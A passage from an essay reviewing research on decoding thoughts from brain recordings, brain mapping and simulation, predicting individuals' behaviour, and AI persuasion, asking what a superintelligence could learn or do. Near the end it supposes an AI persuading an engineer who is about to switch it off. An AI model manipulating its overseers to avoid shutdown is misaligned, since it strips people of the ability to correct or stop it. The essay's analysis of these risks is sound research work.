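Freer thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quote, the decoder produced mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues couldn't tell whether these phrases reflected what the person had been thinking, so they didn't publish them. Researchers have no correct transcript of free thought, so they have little to train a decoder on and can check its output only by asking the person.

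A device for decoding attempted speech might reveal things its user didn't mean to say. Decoders trained only on attempted speech also recognised some inner speech. Kunz and colleagues found they could largely prevent this by training the decoder with examples of inner speech labelled as silence, though they tested this method only on existing recordings.

One device meant to decode inner speech started decoding only after the user silently said a keyword, which served as a password. In live tests with one participant, it correctly recognised whether she had said the keyword 98.75 percent of the time. This safeguard protects people from accidental disclosure, but whoever controls the software could switch it off.

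### What decoding still requires

Decoders still need training data, cooperation, a suitable task and special equipment. Of these requirements, the need for large amounts of data from each new person is shrinking fastest.

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin describe a decoder that turns fMRI recordings into text. They needed 16 hours of recordings from each volunteer, made while the person listened to stories, to build an *encoding model*, which predicts brain activity from what a person hears. A language model then suggested possible next words, and the decoder kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched the actual recording. It could recover the general meaning of speech that people heard or imagined, and even of silent videos. It usually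 couldn't recover the exact words, partly because each fMRI image mixes the effects of several seconds of speech. A decoder trained on other people's brains did much worse.

Newer systems can learn more from other people's brain recordings. Brain-IT, from Michal Irani's laboratory at Israel's Weizmann Institute, reconstructs pictures people are viewing in an fMRI scanner. 财联社's *AI“读心”新突破* (2026) reports that Brain-IT used a public collection of about 73,000 pairs of images and scans from eight people. The team also trained a model to predict brain activity from pictures, which let them create artificial scans for many more images.

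Brain-IT groups small cubes of brain that respond to similar things, even if they are in different places in different people. It uses their activity to predict the content and rough layout of the picture a person saw, and an image generator turns those predictions into an image. Hayadan, an Israeli science site, reported in October 2026 that one hour of scans from a new person gave results similar to those that earlier methods needed 40 hours of scans to achieve. That hour is used to adapt a system already trained on other people.

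Combining people's data also helps with typing. Brain2Qwerty v2 had a median word error rate of 66.5 percent when trained on each person alone and 47.8 percent when trained on all nine volunteers. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) aims to reconstruct images from a new person's brain recordings without training on any of that person's data. Transfer to new people is far from solved for speech, and *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026) made doing it efficiently one of its challenges.

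People have fewer chances to refuse when a decoder needs less data, but it still needs their cooperation. Tang's volunteers could stop the decoder from working by doing a different mental task while they listened. When they heard two speakers at once, it recovered the speech of the one they were paying attention to. Someone who didn't want to reveal what she was hearing could think about something else. This might not work against a better decoder that could also read the distracting thoughts, and it would help little if she were afraid to resist.

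In the news article that Scientific American republished, Huth and Horikawa both say that their methods require consent and can't reveal private thoughts. Horikawa warns in his paper that the need for long recordings from willing people may currently help to ensure consent, but that better ways of matching one brain to another could reduce that need.

The task still restricts decoders more tightly. They can now handle larger vocabularies, more varied sentences and scenes recalled from memory, but the person usually has to do something close to what the system was trained on. Irani hopes to decode dreams one day, but her team's current method works on still pictures. She points out that an fMRI scan takes about two seconds, while the images in a video or dream can change dozens of times a second.

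Some of the equipment has become quicker to use. d'Oleire Uquillas's *Reading Minds (Almost)* describes a Princeton system that, after about an hour of training on a person's brain, produces a rough picture about 15 seconds after she sees an image. Most of the delay comes from the blood-oxygen signal. But she still has to lie in a large, expensive scanner. MEG usually requires people to keep still in a magnetically shielded room, as TechSpot notes, and implants require surgery.

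MEG may become more portable. Brain2Qwerty v2 worked nearly as well with half the sensors, and its developers hope to use newer sensors that work at room temperature. Those sensors would still have to be close to the person's head, so an AI could not use them to read someone's thoughts from a distance.

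## Experiments that map, simulate and steer brains

Decoding a woman's silent words doesn't reveal the rule *f* by which her brain changes from one moment to the next. To find such rules, neuroscientists are mapping the connections between neurons and building simulations from the maps. They are also training encoding models, which predict brain activity without a map.

### How researchers make a connectome

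Making a connectome destroys the brain tissue. Researchers preserve it with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals so that the cells show up under an electron microscope, and cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair. They photograph every slice, then use AI to line up the images and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a program that starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same cell. Such programs sometimes join two neurons or break one in half, so people have to check and correct the results, a step researchers call proofreading.

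The FlyWire project produced the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between identified neurons. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and the mapped links account for fewer than half of the brain's roughly 130 million. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, estimates that proofreading the map took more than 33 person-years.

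Two maps from 2026 cover the nerve cord, a fly's equivalent of the spinal cord, as well as the brain. A team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published the map of a female fly in June, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). In September, the Janelia Research Campus, Google and others published the map of a male, with 166,700 neurons and 125 million connections. The male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

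For mammals, researchers have mapped only small samples. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. A human sample of about the same size contains some 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully proofread 104. It came from a patient with epilepsy and is about a millionth of a human brain, according to Jain and Lichtman (2026) in *From Pixels to Minds*.

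### What a human map would take

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 516,000 times as many as the male fly's nervous system:

86,000,000,000 / 166,700 ≈ 516,000

The fly took 44 years of labour. At the same rate per neuron, one human brain would take about 23 million years. This estimate is probably too low, because mammals' neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimated that proofreading a mouse brain might take 100,000 person-years, which is more than five times as much labour per neuron as the fly.

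Automation is lowering the cost of mapping brains. In 2023, Wellcome expected a mouse connectome to cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported, the best AI methods had made proofreading about as cheap as imaging. IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment* forecasts a cost closer to $30 million for a whole mouse brain in the near future. Much of the saving would come from protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of proteins so that software can match up its fragments. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing these barcodes, expected them to help cut costs at least a hundredfold.

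A human brain has about 1,229 times as many neurons as a mouse's 70 million. If costs grew in proportion, the three estimates would imply:

| Basis of the estimate | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's 2023 figures | $7.2–21.3 billion | $9–26 trillion |
| Proofreading at the same cost as imaging | $400–600 million | $490–740 billion |
| IFP's forecast | $30 million | $37 billion |

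The last row relies on methods that nobody has yet used on a whole mouse brain. All three could be too low, because the difference between human and mouse brains is greater in volume than in number of neurons. The BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* puts a mouse brain at about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample, and a human brain at about 2,000 times the size of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

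Funding all this would produce only the map. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a working emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away.

### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome records how many synapses connect one neuron to another. Mineault lists some other things a simulation needs, including how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how much input makes each neuron fire. Researchers have to guess these numbers, take them from other experiments, or adjust them until the simulation behaves properly.

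The map also omits most of the brain's chemistry. Jain and Lichtman explain that substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit works, often without altering anything visible under a standard microscope. The same wiring can therefore behave differently at different times. Biologists have had a map of the nematode worm's 302 neurons since 1986 but still can't explain how its genes, wiring and behaviour are related.

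Brains also change as they learn, but a connectome captures a single moment. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared maps from different flies and found that the strong connections were mostly the same. But the number of synapses in a connection was surprisingly variable. In a region needed for learning, one fly had almost twice as many cells of the most common type as another.

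This matters more for people, since learning shapes the human cortex much more than a fly's brain. A complete map of one volunteer's brain might show a great deal about how human brains work but almost nothing about another person's memories. Getting those from wiring would require slicing up that person's brain, so connectomes are no use for spying on living people.

### How well fly simulations work

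Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a simulation with very simple neurons. Each has a voltage *v* that drifts towards a resting value of −52 millivolts:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

Here *g* is the input from other neurons, and *T* sets how slowly the voltage changes. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. Each time a neuron fires, it changes *g* in every neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, up if it excites them and down if it inhibits them. All the neurons have the same electrical properties, and 0.275 was the only number the researchers could adjust.

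When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the neuron that makes a fly extend its feeding tube fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. The simulation also predicted that a certain group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. When the researchers used light to switch these neurons on in live flies, the flies became less willing to feed on weak sugar water.

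The researchers tested 164 of the simulation's predictions, and 91 percent were right. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in live flies to see whether the feeding tube moved. It moved for only 14 of them, so a rule that always predicted no movement would have been right 87 percent of the time. The simulation was right 95 percent of the time, and 10 of the 11 types it predicted would move the tube did so. Its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84 percent.

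Some of the model's errors had clear causes. Real neurons often fire without any stimulus, so an inhibitory neuron can have an effect just by reducing that firing. The simulated neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibition alone has no effect. The model also leaves out internal states such as hunger, and chemical signals that travel beyond the synapse.

It has no way to learn either. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a virtual body that walked and groomed itself, but the simulated brain couldn't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). After the male fly's map came out in September, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement.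 The Beat Saber player had trained heavily on one song and made little use of visual input. In other projects, a separately trained program on top of the connectome could be producing the gameplay.

Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain simulations on ten properties, and none scored highly on all of them. They see data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle, but they think faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, are increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. Some teams have already simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has to test whether computers could handle that many, but they used simplified neurons and no human wiring map.

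### Predicting brain activity without a map

Horikawa's decoder estimated the features of a video from brain activity. An encoding model works in the opposite direction. In its simplest form:

activity at one point in the brain = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each *f* is a feature of what the person is seeing or hearing, and researchers fit the weights *w* to recordings.

Meta's TRIBE (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) uses a more complicated formula, a neural network that combines features from existing AI models of text, sound and video to predict an fMRI recording. It won a 2025 competition in which 263 teams predicted people's brain responses to films.

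Its successor, TRIBE v2, draws on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on other researchers' recordings of 25 people, each scanned for many hours, then tested it on 695 others. It predicted a new group's average response more accurately than most individual members' own recordings did. In the dataset with the clearest signal, its predictions correlated with the group average at nearly 0.4, about twice the figure for a typical member. The predictions therefore accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in that average (0.4 squared).

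The model was less accurate for individuals, but it improved after further training on up to an hour of a person's scans. It was then two to four times as accurate as a simple linear model trained only on that person's data. Its accuracy kept rising as the researchers added training data, without levelling off.

d'Ascoli and colleagues then repeated classic experiments on the model instead of on people. When they gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, it predicted activity in the regions that real scans had linked to each. It also predicted that sentences would engage the left side of the brain more than lists of words would. Neuroscientists already knew these results. A harder test would be to predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody had run.

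More specialised models may do better on particular tasks. *RABBiT* (2026) describes a model of brain responses to speech that outperformed TRIBE v2 even in visual areas, although TRIBE v2 was tested without the video it normally uses.

These models predict the brain's responses without copying its mechanism. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex, which has some 16 billion neurons, so each point represents roughly 800,000 of them. Researchers can work at a finer scale in mice. Before slicing up the MICrONS sample, the team recorded how more than 70,000 of the mouse's neurons responded to videos. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an encoding model trained on those recordings. The model lets researchers compare what a neuron responds to with its shape and position. Very few datasets include both neural activity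 and wiring from the same animal.

### Choosing what people see to change their brain activity

An encoding model can also help researchers choose a stimulus that will produce a particular brain response. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT did this with monkeys in 2019. They trained a model to predict how neurons in part of the visual system would respond to a picture. A computer then altered the pixels of new pictures until the model predicted the strongest possible response. The resulting pictures looked like abstract textures and made the neurons about 40 percent more active than natural photographs did. The researchers also tried to excite one group of neurons while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded.

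Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with people and language in 2024. They scanned five volunteers reading 1,000 sentences, then used a language model to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to other sentences. They searched about 1.8 million sentences and picked some predicted to excite those areas and some predicted to barely activate them. In new volunteers, the first set produced about 86 percent more activity than ordinary sentences, and the second about 98 percent less. Surprising sentences with strained grammar drew the strongest responses, and plain everyday ones drew the weakest.

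The new volunteers had contributed no data to the model's training. A decoder usually needs hours of cooperation from the person it reads, but a stimulus chosen with an encoding model can affect a stranger who only looks at a screen. Meta has published TRIBE v2's weights, so other people can now search for videos, sounds or text that the model predicts will produce a chosen pattern of activity across the brain.

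Having more activity in the language areas isn't the same as believing a sentence or acting on it. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) tested one possible link to behaviour. It used Meta's published weights to predict brain responses to the first minute of YouTube videos, then summarised the overall strength of the response at each second:

e = √((P₁² + P₂² + … + P_V²) / V)

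Each *P* is the predicted activity at one of *V* = 20,484 points. This score didn't predict which moments viewers replayed. Overall strength is a crude measure, and a pattern in particular regions might predict replays better. But a company can find out which moments people replay by counting the replays.

### What a superintelligence could do by thinking

A superintelligence could take over the parts of connectomics done on a computer, such as tracing and proofreading. Wellcome estimated in 2023 that proofreading would make up more than 95 percent of the combined cost of imaging and proofreading a mouse brain. But even if proofreading were free, imaging the brain would still take 20 electron microscopes about five years. At the same speed, a human brain would take 200,000 microscope-years, or 20 years with 10,000 microscopes. An AI might design much faster microscopes, but it would still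 have to get them built and supply them with tissue.

A superintelligence could probably learn more from the images too. Software can already predict which neurotransmitter a fly's neuron uses from electron microscope images, and a superintelligence might be able to estimate synapse strength in a similar way, if the images contain some trace of it. Recordings of living brains would help, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that several different models often fit the same recording. To choose between them, researchers have to switch neurons on or off and observe the effects. Those experiments run at the speed of the animal, so if a memory takes a month to settle, the AI would have to wait a month to observe it.

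A superintelligence might save time by studying small animals first. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring wiring, chemistry and activity together in worms, flies and young zebrafish, then using what they learn to infer function from wiring in larger brains. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset on the activity and wiring of the same larval zebrafish. A superintelligence could analyse such data far more thoroughly than people can, and it might find rules that also hold in human brains. To apply those rules to one person's memories, it would still need evidence from that person's brain or from what they say and do.

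## Experiments that predict and change behaviour without brain data

Words and choices are much easier to collect than brain recordings, and for many purposes they may be all a machine needs. For example, an AI could try to predict whether passengers will accept a new bus network or complain about it from what they have said and done before. Researchers have tested how accurately machines can predict people's behaviour from such evidence, and how much they can change what people choose and believe.

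### A model trained on ten million choices

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024, *Centaur*) rewrote 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, as plain text. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns from the results which one pays better. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and what the same person had already done. The extra training took about five days on a single chip.

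They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The score was the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to a choice before the person made it. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one that gave 50 percent to each of two options would score 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments 0.56. Centaur typically gave the choices people made a probability of about 64 percent, while Llama gave them 56 percent and the specialised models 57 percent.

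Centaur also predicted behaviour in some experiments it hadn't trained on. The training data included a game in which people send spaceships to other planets in search of treasure, and Centaur still outperformed the specialised model when the spaceships became magic carpets. It also did so when a slot-machine game had three options instead of two. These are fairly small changes. Binz and colleagues had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. On logical reasoning problems, Centaur outperformed Llama but typically gave the answers people chose a probability of only about 19 percent.

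A model can match people's answers without working the way people do, and several critics argue that Centaur is an example. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) questioned whether it understands instructions. In one test, they added the instruction "Please choose option A" to multiple-choice questions (Live Science, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). Someone who understood this would choose A every time, but Centaur kept choosing the answers that fitted the original experiments. Ding compared it to a student who has overprepared for an exam and learned tricks for guessing the answers.

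*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar concern. People often repeat their last choice, for example, so a program could predict many choices from that habit without information about the task. Critics quoted by Science (2025) pointed out that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and had superhuman reaction times.

Binz and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They had Centaur play a game in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, feeding its choices back in as if a person had made them. Its runs showed a similar mix of styles. Its internal activations also predicted fMRI recordings better than Llama's did, although its training included no brain data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges the mix of styles but objects that Centaur can't process anything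 visual or spatial, as people do when they play.

Centaur has most likely learned many regularities in how people behave in such experiments without copying the process that produces them. These regularities are enough to predict how people will play another round of slot machines, but they would be less useful for predicting how people will react to something unprecedented, where the same patterns may not hold.

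### Simulating a particular person

Centaur models people in general, but other researchers have tried to simulate particular individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read what a person had said and then answered further questions as it expected that person to. The researchers removed questions that overlapped too much with the interview.

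Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again. Even they matched their earlier answers only 79.5 percent of the time.

| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics (age, gender, race and so on) | 60.4% |
| Simulation from surveys | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
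| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A simulation given only someone's demographics was barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and the consistency of the person's own answers. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Sometimes the transcript stated the answer, and sometimes the model inferred it, for example that a full-time student probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor.

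An earlier version of the study reported a score of 85 percent. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this was the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's consistency. The best simulation in the table would score 92 percent by that measure, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75 percent.

The extra detail didn't help predict how people played the games, such as how much money they shared with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 for a rule that always guessed the group average. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulations also came closer than real people to making the choices that would earn the most money.

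Peng and colleagues ran a harder test. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins were 74.8 percent accurate, meaning their answers were off by about a quarter of the scale on average. But random answers scored 62.9 percent, a language model given no information about the person scored 73.4, and one given only demographics scored 74.6.

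The twins were somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. The average correlation between their answers and people's (where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match) was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Their answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they answered too many factual questions correctly. In a classic experiment, they tended to stick with the default option, as people do, but they didn't in a new version, probably because the language model was drawing on descriptions of the classic experiment in its training data.

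The two teams' results differ partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues got their best results on subjects like politics, religion and family, which people had often talked about in their interviews. Peng and colleagues used many new situations that people's earlier answers barely covered. The teams also used different models, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the average correlation above 0.23.

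The correlations in Park and colleagues' earlier version were much higher, but they were calculated across one person's answers to many questions, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across many people's answers to one question. A simulation can do well on the first measure just by rating honesty above littering, as almost everyone does, so a high score is little evidence that it captures how one person differs from another.

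### Why averages are easier to predict

Suppose four passengers rate a new bus route 2, 5, 7 and 10 out of 10, for an average of 6. A model that predicts 6 for each of them gets the average right but misses the individual ratings by 4, 1, 1 and 4 points, or 2.5 points on average. The model includes nothing about what makes the passengers different, but that doesn't matter if the council only looks at the average rating.

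Predicting individuals requires information about those differences, and weak information barely helps. If a forecaster makes the best use of a clue that has a correlation of *r* with people's answers, the typical error, as a fraction of what it would be if the forecaster guessed the average for everyone, is:

√(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.2 makes the typical prediction error only 2 percent smaller than it would be if we guessed the average for everyone. Halving the error would take a correlation of about 0.87.

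Errors about individuals cancel out in an average only if they go in different directions. If the model had guessed 8 for every passenger, the average would be 2 points too high, and adding another thousand similar passengers wouldn't help. Language models make many errors of this kind. The average answer from Peng and colleagues' twins was typically about as inaccurate as the average from a survey of ten people. Park and colleagues' best simulations were good at predicting which of five experiments would have larger effects, but they typically exaggerated the effects almost fivefold.

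Events in someone's life are harder to predict than survey answers. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds in more than 4,000 American families. They had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best entries accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and only about 5 percent for outcomes such as eviction. Accounting for 20 percent of the variation reduces the typical error by about 11 percent. A simple formula with four pieces of information did nearly as well as the best entries.

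Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why prediction had been so hard. In 2024, they concluded that large datasets and complex algorithms often wouldn't solve the problem, because surveys miss some important things and other important events happen after the survey ends. An AI interviewer that asks follow-up questions might discover more of what surveys miss, but it couldn't learn about events that haven't happened yet, such as a nine-year-old meeting a particular teacher at thirteen. Park and colleagues' test doesn't show whether language models have made such long-range forecasts easier, since it compared answers given around the same time.

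### Learning to steer people by practising on an imitation

A machine can use even a crude model of people to influence them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that worked out for itself how to steer people's choices:

1. The researchers recorded people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions.
2. A neural network, the *learner model*, trained on these recordings to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far.
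3. A second network, the *adversary*, practised on the learner model. It controlled part of the task, such as which choices paid off, and earned points when the learner model did what it wanted.
4. The adversary then tried the same thing on new people.

Practising on an imitation let the adversary make far more attempts than it could have on human volunteers. A company with millions of users might be able to skip the imitation and train a system directly on their feedback.

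In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right. Some choices earned a smiley face, worth one cent. The adversary was meant to steer people toward a side the researchers had picked in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, but it could control their timing. It planned each move using the state of the learner model, which tracked the person's choices. The 157 participants chose the target side 70 percent of the time. Without steering, people given equal numbers of rewards on both sides might choose each about half the time.

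The researchers found several of the adversary's tactics by watching it play against the learner model. It often began by placing many rewards on the target side. Once the learner model had settled there, the adversary used up the other side's rewards on turns when the model would probably miss them. If the learner model switched sides, the adversary briefly increased the rewards on the target side. Some simulated players tended to try the other side once and then return, so the adversary put a reward there just after they left.

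These tactics depended on how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and got the algorithm to choose the target side 73 percent of the time. The same adversary reached only 58 percent against the simulated humans. The adversary trained on simulated humans did even worse against Q-learning, at 55 percent.

The second experiment used no information about the individual. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose the order of the symbols, without access to anyone's responses. It placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert. The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

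The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any amount of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to give back. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot in the early rounds to win people's trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Another version aimed for equal earnings, and the gap between its earnings and people's was smaller than with random repayments. The same method can therefore help people or exploit them, depending on the goal.

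People in these experiments had little at stake and few options, and the adversary controlled the feedback they learned from. Outside a laboratory, a person can ask a friend, look something up or walk away. But the learner model was extremely simple, with no more than ten units of memory. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues have since used networks with only four units to study how such steering works and to develop a way of detecting it. So a machine can exploit some human habits using a model far simpler than a mind.

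### Persuasion with and without personal details

Persuasion experiments test more directly whether knowing about a person makes it easier to change her mind. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans briefly debate either another person or GPT-4 online. In some debates, the opponent had information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, such as that students should wear school uniforms.

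GPT-4 with the personal facts had 81 percent higher odds of increasing participants' agreement with its side than a human without the facts. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64 percent of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher than the human's, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human debaters gained nothing detectable from the facts, though they had only a few minutes to use them.

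The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) have since found a calculation error, which they report in *Author Correction*. The facts seemed to raise GPT-4's odds by 49 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase, so the experiment doesn't establish that they made GPT-4 more persuasive.

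Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and her reasons for it into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations with personal details attached, or used such details to select the replies most likely to persuade her. Averaged over all three, personalisation added less than half a point:

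| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting the replies predicted to persuade most, for open models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message, for GPT-4o | 2.94 |

Simply telling a model to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, so personalisation added roughly a twentieth to that. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values or to draw out their experiences with sympathetic questions worked worse than the simple instruction. Including more information helped most, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

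These results are more compatible than they first seem. Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates of each kind with GPT-4, so their data are consistent with either a large benefit from personal facts or none. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a small benefit.

The models could also argue at greater length in the larger study. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, whereas one model in the larger study made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts. Suppose there are 20 arguments for a policy, and each person would find only one of them convincing. Knowing its opponent would greatly help a debater with time for one argument, but not one that could make all 20. This may explain some of the difference in results, though neither experiment tested it.

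Personalisation might also work better in other forms. Hackenburg and Margetts had found that tailoring messages to people's demographics didn't help, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they warn against concluding that AI can't personalise effectively. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that it is more useful to ask which way of personalising works best. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies persuasion that adapts to signals from people's bodies, which goes beyond what they say about themselves. It also cites studies in which changing a chatbot's emotional style affected people's trust in it without consistently changing how much they donated.

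A chatbot without a personal profile can respond to the individual. If a woman says she opposes a new bus lane because her mother can't walk far, the chatbot can talk about her mother's bus stop. This may partly explain why conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message. A low figure for personalisation therefore means that facts collected beforehand added little to what the model could achieve by talking to people.

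*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. People who talked to the AI also gave Save the Children an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, compared with about 7 pence more for people who talked to professional fundraisers.

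Speed seems to have mattered more than insight into the listener. The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours being coached with a tool based on the AI. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. The researchers suggest that making more claims may raise the chance of including the one a person is most receptive to, but they can't separate this from other explanations with their data.

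After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fundraising study, researchers asked people to make a new donation decision after about four and a half months and could no longer detect any effect. This fading matters less to an AI that needs someone's agreement only on the day of a vote than to one that needs lasting support.

### Whether influence requires understanding an individual

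A machine doesn't need to understand an individual mind to influence it. The adversary in the symbol experiment made people make mistakes more often without seeing any of their responses, and chatbots could change a person's opinions without a profile of the person. But both relied on knowledge of people in general. The adversary had learned when people tend to lose concentration, and the chatbots had learned from human writing what counts as a good argument.

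Knowing about the individual could still help when the aim is to influence a particular person. Nearly all these results are averages, which can be large even if many people don't change. In the 2026 study, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans. That would be an excellent result for a campaign, but a 52 percent chance of failure would be a serious problem for an AI that had to win over one engineer who was about to switch it off.

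It is unclear how much a better model of her would improve its chances. The persuasion experiments mostly gave machines a few demographic facts, an opinion or a short explanation, far less than someone could learn from years of her private messages. They also dealt with policies and small donations, and people may be easier to persuade about those than about a decision they consider dangerous.

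## What deployed systems infer about people, and what privacy law covers

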